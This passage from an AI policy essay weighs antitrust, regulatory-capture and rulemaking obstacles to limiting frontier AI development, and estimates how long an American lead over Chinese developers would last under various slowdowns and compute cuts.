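The reader also objects that making the rules would take too long. An ordinary federal rule takes 12 to 24 months, and the reader expects four to six years from the first draft of a new statute to an enforceable rule. Another commenter replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the government had already restrained AI companies in 2026 without clear authority. Those examples support the case for a short halt in a crisis, but a lasting link between tests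 and limits needs published thresholds, trained evaluators and a way to appeal. A company with a training run at stake would have good reason to challenge an improvised version in court.

### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

Companies could instead agree on limits among themselves, such as the common ceiling based on pretraining loss that OpenAI proposed. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles a cartel's limits on output. Violations can bring a fine of $100 million or more for a company and up to ten years in prison for its executives.

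A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree among themselves to limits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the hazard. AI companies could argue that their case is different, but their lawyers would find it hard to promise a win.

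The risk depends on what the companies agree on. Sharing a test or a common format for incident reports leaves each company free to compete, but agreeing on a date to start the next training run does not. A company may also slow down alone, as Anthropic did, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, as their employees did in July.

The government could reduce the antitrust risk of an agreement between companies. The Justice Department can state that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. The Defense Production Act also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives participants who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 for companies supplying medical equipment. For AI, the provision looks more promising than the Act's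 power to allocate materials, because the companies would have consented. The government would still have to justify the agreement on national defence grounds.

### The White House Accord and the Manchester Compact

Anthropic and OpenAI have already made promises in a government-sponsored agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that the Accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to those Anthropic took. The companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, who could supply the measurements for a limit, but the pledge gives no official the power to impose one.

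On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Independent checks in several countries would help a later agreement on limits, because each government would have some evidence about the others' companies. But the Compact is still a proposal, and its four subjects do not include a threshold at which anyone must stop.

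### Regulatory capture and abuse of power

Critics from the industry and the political right argue that a strong regulator would serve the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that if only companies with many lawyers can comply, the incumbents will write the rules and shut out competitors. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the costs and shape common standards more easily than new competitors can. Khan describes mandatory audits and tests as a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier.

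Anthropic's size thresholds answer part of this. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earned $100 million and spent $400 million on research would have no obligations under its framework. (It would have none even if the model were dangerous, which is the price of the exemption.)

The exemption ends once a startup grows, and a power to block models can then hurt it more than a duty to publish reports would. If the agency takes six months to clear the startup's model, older companies sell their approved models in the meantime. OpenAI's plan avoids this by letting a developer proceed once the deadline passes, but then an understaffed agency would approve everything by default. A better rule might require the agency to persuade a court before extending a hold past the deadline.

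Influence over the tests is harder to prevent. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to pressure from the most technically capable party, here the developers. Khan's remedy is ordinary administrative procedure, with public notice, comments and a stated reason for every change. This would help, but it is slow, and capability thresholds might need revision several times a year.

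The Blaze also doubts the warnings themselves. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, a fear that now looks exaggerated. This is a good argument against stopping development because of a prediction alone, but a weaker one against limits tied to tests, since GPT-2 would not have come near any trigger in use today.

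Officials might also use a blocking power to reward friends and punish enemies. Fist and colleagues recommend only policies that avoid creating an apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Anthropic lists several possible protections. The agency might have to ask a court for every penalty, act only on the four listed violations rather than its own view of the risk, and treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency it could impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

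An agency bound by these protections may not use its own judgement, so it can do little when an evaluator is too lenient. The protections are still better than the improvised restrictions of summer 2026. Officials already had enough informal power to hold back a release, so the lack of a statute did not protect companies from arbitrary treatment.

### How far behind China is

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American limits would do little for safety if they only changed which country built the most dangerous models.

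In December ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The first estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of about seven months, which compares public release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer.

The larger figure is based on compute. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, and that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It calculates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

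A simple calculation gives a similar result. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 3 each year, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, and a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about 13 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the lead is about 10 months.

ChinaTalk prefers to describe developers that follow a few months behind the leader as "drafting", like cyclists who save effort by riding behind another rider. Besides distilling models, these developers can buy the same training data and reinforcement learning tasks more cheaply, skip methods that failed for others, and pick up ideas from published research, gossip or espionage.

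### How long the lead would last

If the United States stopped completely and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would reach the American level in about 6.5 months with copying as useful as it is now, or about 13.5 months doing everything themselves. The actual time is probably in between, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt falls within this range.

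Most of the rules under discussion would slow American companies, not stop them. If progress continues at a fraction s of its old pace, a gap of g months lasts g / (1 − s) months:

| American pace | Months until China catches up, if copying stays as useful | Months until China catches up, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Half | 13 | 27 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 41 |

The last row is for six-month builds with a three-month wait during which all work on the successor stops. A waiting period that let companies continue that work with older models would shrink the lead much less.

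ChinaTalk also concludes that limits on compute would shorten the American lead but probably not eliminate it. On IFP's figures, each halving of American research compute shortens the lead by about 3.3 months. AI Futures Project's strictest compute shares could cut a company's effective research compute to a sixth, from 60 units to 10, which would take away about 8.4 months. The Americans would then be 4.6 months ahead of a China that worked alone, or little more than two months ahead if China closed half of that gap by copying. This calculation assumes that Chinese companies divide their compute as American ones do now. ChinaTalk's conclusion is convincing for moderate cuts, but the strictest ones would leave almost no margin for error.

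If American companies instead delayed the release of each new model by another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. But the delay would not slow American companies' internal use of those models to build successors.

### What would reverse the conclusion

Theft would weaken this argument most. A government that stole the weights of the best American model would catch up that day, even if a chip shortage meant it could run fewer copies. A country that plans to slow down therefore needs to secure its models first, which is one reason to make security a condition for training.

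Smuggling and Chinese production could also shrink the compute advantage. If it fell from 16 times to 4 times, the lead it supports would fall from 13 months to 6.5, before accounting for any copying. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants to combine limits at home with export controls on chips and restrictions on China's remote use of data centres. If these measures worked, they would lengthen the lead.

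Some analysts suspect that Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with better methods. ChinaTalk questions this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also reach American companies. But the estimate depends on this judgement, and good methods can achieve a lot. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

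Better defences against copying would strengthen the case for acting alone. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. A grey market in China also resells access to Claude through foreign proxies.

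Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers have to see the files it edits and the commands it runs. Another developer can train a new model on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. ChinaTalk mentions a campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks.

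Agentic coding is the ability a model most needs to help build its successor, and ChinaTalk considers it the area where China is closest to the United States. An average gap of seven months may therefore overstate the American lead in automated research. If the United States moved at half its old pace, China would catch up in about 13 to 27 months, or in about 4 to 9 if automated research doubled China's pace.

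In that situation, an American limit would probably not last without a matching Chinese one. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline falls far short of the inspections a shared limit would need.
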